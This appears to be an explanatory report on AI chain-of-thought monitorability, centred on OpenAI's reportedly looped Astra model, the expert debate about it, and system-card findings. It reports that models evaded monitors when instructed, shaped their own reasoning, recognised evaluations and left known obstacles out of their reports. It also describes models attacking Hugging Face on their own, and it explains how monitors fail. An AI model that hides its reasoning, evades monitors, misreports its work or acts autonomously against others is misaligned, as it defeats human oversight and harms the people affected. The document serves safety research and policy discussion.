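A natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state in sentences, so it can express more than a list of likely next tokens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns a hidden state into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the state from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards them for accurate reconstruction.

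Anthropic's plain-language introduction, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that the method uses reconstruction because nobody knows in advance what a hidden state means. If a state contains the idea of Italy and the description leaves it out, the state should be harder for the second model to rebuild. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training. They also used the method to audit models.

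If such a tool were applied after every step of a looped model, it might reveal that the model represents the user as a possible tester, even when the predicted next token stays "Sure". But an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truthful description, because the two models could develop a private code that carries the right information in words that mislead a human reader.

The looped model's later steps also don't depend on the description unless the model has to continue from it. Sheffield and colleagues consider a design in which every state passes through such a description before the next step. If the descriptions are long enough for almost perfect reconstruction, the model can compute the same thing it would have computed without them. Sheffield and colleagues therefore do not count this text as a bottleneck, and the opaque serial depth stays high.

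## What happened when OpenAI was reported to use recurrent depth in Astra?

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra but would also make less of its thinking visible. The technique was recurrent depth, which means running the same layers several times before producing each token. According to *OpenAI新模型“Astra”*, a Chinese summary of the article by 董 (Dong Jing), OpenAI was reportedly keeping the number of loops low so that Astra's reasoning stayed visible, and other large AI companies were discussing the same method.

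On the same day, OpenAI announced it would deploy Astra with extra monitoring of its chain of thought, as Gizmodo noted. It released the model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later.

### What the comparison with GPT-4 rules out

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X on 2 September. IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026) translates the whole post into Chinese. Pachocki wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He said that the computation graphs of OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, are less than twice as deep as GPT-4's.

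Pachocki probably meant something close to opaque serial depth when he referred to the depth of a computation graph. His statement rules out a model far deeper than its predecessors, but it doesn't rule out looping. If GPT-4 ran 100 layers for each token, for instance, Astra could run 195, either as 65 layers used three times or as 195 separate layers used once. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers.

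OpenAI has been less clear about whether Astra loops at all. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of the looped design to keep the model's reasoning legible. That amounts to acknowledging the design, but Pachocki left the details for later. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that OpenAI disputes The Information's reporting. According to Mills, OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but denies that it intended this. A week after the reply, Raschka still treated the architecture as a rumour.

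### A lost safeguard or a bad precedent

Some critics feared that OpenAI was giving up one of its few working safeguards. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". He pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. OpenAI had since promised to invest in monitoring chains of thought in real time, and Wildeford thought moving away from them would be a step in the wrong direction.

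Other critics worried less about Astra than about its successors. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s new reasoning technique alarms AI safety experts* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, who did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models but warned that OpenAI could now massively increase the recurrence and destroy monitorability. Several experts told Kahn that competitors were likely to copy the method and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in a reply to Pachocki that the precedent was a concern even if OpenAI itself went no further.

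Pachocki's depth figure is a better answer to Adler and Wildeford than to Kokotajlo, because a model that loops only a little may stay readable and still convince competitors that looping is worthwhile. Pachocki also worried about a race, but he thought the danger came from the news coverage. If other companies believe that OpenAI's lead comes from heavy looping, they have a reason to try it themselves.

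The two sides had recently agreed on the value of written reasoning. Pachocki co-wrote the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. The paper describes monitorability as a new and fragile opportunity, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice for AI models, developers file such reports with the AI Office.

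In his post, Pachocki agreed that monitoring was becoming more difficult but attributed this to causes other than architecture. He explained them four days later in an essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026):

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions in training, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free of that pressure.
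- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much more capable even when they write out no reasoning at all.

These causes could all operate in a model without loops. But the third works the way looping is supposed to, by letting a model do more before it writes a word. Pretraining could therefore be reducing monitorability, with looping adding to the effect.

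### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI published a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), on the day of the release. OpenAI's tests showed that the model's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models.

In the main tests, a monitor model answered questions about what Astra had done. Some asked whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, as in the tests of DiffusionGemma, and others whether Astra had tried to cheat on a programming task. OpenAI scored the monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

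g-mean² = (share of true cases detected) × (share of other cases correctly cleared)

A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that always raises an alarm scores zero. The table shows the results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over all the tests.

| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
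|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline occurred because Astra's chains of thought were shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, so they left out evidence that the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length, most of the gap disappeared. A gap remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In these tests, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave other reasons for them in its chain of thought. According to OpenAI, several of the better results for monitors that saw only actions came from flaws in the tests.

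The largest change was in controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought. This matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for its own purposes. A typical task asks the model to answer an exam question while reasoning only in lowercase letters. When the chain of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the older GPT-5.5 Thinking complied only 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

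Astra could also do much more without written reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that it can now complete tasks about ten times as long this way, measured by how long they take a person. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a mode without reasoning.

Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. In one set of sabotage tests, however, a specialised monitor with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught almost all of the sabotage. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk of it evading detection is mostly confined to tasks it can do without much reasoning.

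OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged Astra to be better aligned. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. But Astra is harder to monitor, so some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed, though this is less likely for conspicuous acts such as deleting a user's data.

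OpenAI wrote that it would not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say where the limit is.

### Did looping cause the decline?

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. Controllability increased during reinforcement learning for Astra, which it had not done for previous models. But this denial does not cover the gain in what Astra can do without written reasoning, which OpenAI says is correlated with controllability. If looping improved Astra's unwritten reasoning, it might have affected controllability indirectly.

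Raschka saw no evidence against the architecture. In his view, a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it needs to write less to correct them. He compared two models from the GPT-5.6 family: Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable. This is a plausible explanation of why Astra writes less, but looping would have the same effect if it let the model do more computation before each token. An overseer has less to read whatever the cause, and we can't tell from the length of the reasoning which explanation is right.

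In November, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki published a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They used two proxies for monitorability, the same two abilities that had increased in Astra:

- **Ability without a chain of thought.** This improves as the base model, the model before fine-tuning, gets better at predicting text. Some architectural changes improve it too.
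- **Controllability.** Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it.

The researchers call these proxies imperfect, but conclude from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. This supports Pachocki's claim that monitoring would get harder even without a change in architecture. The researchers also list architecture as a separate influence on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which supports part of the critics' case.

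The study therefore separates the two influences in principle, but it doesn't settle how much of Astra's decline came from looping. Settling that would require comparing looped and ordinary models that predict text equally well. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 December, takes up this question. It collects evidence that better text prediction reliably increases what models can do without written reasoning, and argues that architectures such as Astra's reported loops can increase it further. Even if Astra is better at unwritten reasoning than its text prediction would suggest, looping may not be the reason, because OpenAI also changed its training data and reinforcement learning.

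A looped model allows a more direct test. OpenAI could stop Astra after each possible number of steps and measure what it can do without written reasoning. The weights and training data would be the same, so any difference would come from the extra steps. The test would probably exaggerate the benefit of looping, because a model trained to run at full depth may perform badly when stopped early. Lu and colleagues ran a small version of this test on Huginn and found that extra steps barely helped, but Huginn is far too weak to show what looping does in a frontier model.

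### GPT-6.2

The trend continued with OpenAI's next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings of its November system card. The model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and it shows more signs of recognising when it is being evaluated. Both GPT-6.2 models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. Mowshowitz concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters. He accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

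These results don't help identify the cause, because OpenAI has not said whether GPT-6.2 Astra loops more or less than GPT-6 Astra, or the same amount.

### Redwood's proposal for disclosure

A week after the release, Redwood Research proposed a way to get such information without forcing companies to reveal their designs. *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (Redwood Research, 2026) calls for companies to report the opaque serial depth of all their near-frontier models. These are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including prototypes used only for research. Each report would give the greatest depth among the models in significant use and the depth of the most widely used ones.

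An outside evaluator would verify the figures. Interviews with employees might be enough, without access to the architecture, if staff could also report false statements to the evaluator in confidence. Companies would publish how they calculate depth and apply the same method to open-weight models, so that they could state a model's depth as a multiple of one that anyone can check. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 is similar, but GPT-4's depth is secret, and he published no method or outside verification.

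The proposal also includes a measure that could help separate the effect of looping from general capability. A company would estimate how much a new design raises a model's overall benchmark score and how much it raises the score without written reasoning, then compare the two gains with the historical trend. An unusually large gain without written reasoning would suggest that the design specifically increases hidden reasoning.

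Redwood also wants companies to share their evidence on monitorability about every six months and let outside experts run their own tests. It wants each company to publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood admits that this would mean giving up some intellectual property. It also warns that measuring depth may not reveal some hidden communication between AI agents, because agents that share parts of their attention caches could exchange information with only a small increase in depth.

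### What companies have disclosed

By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published Astra's step count, any exit rule or any intermediate answers. Redwood's proposal would not require this, because a company can report a maximum depth without revealing how many steps each token takes. Disclosure about written reasoning is also incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes four indicators, two for the quality of the reasoning and two for how well monitors work with it. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reports all four.

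Companies that release open models have disclosed much more. ByteDance has published Ouro's weights and disclosed that the model uses four steps and how its exit gate was trained, so anyone can run it and decode its answer after each step.
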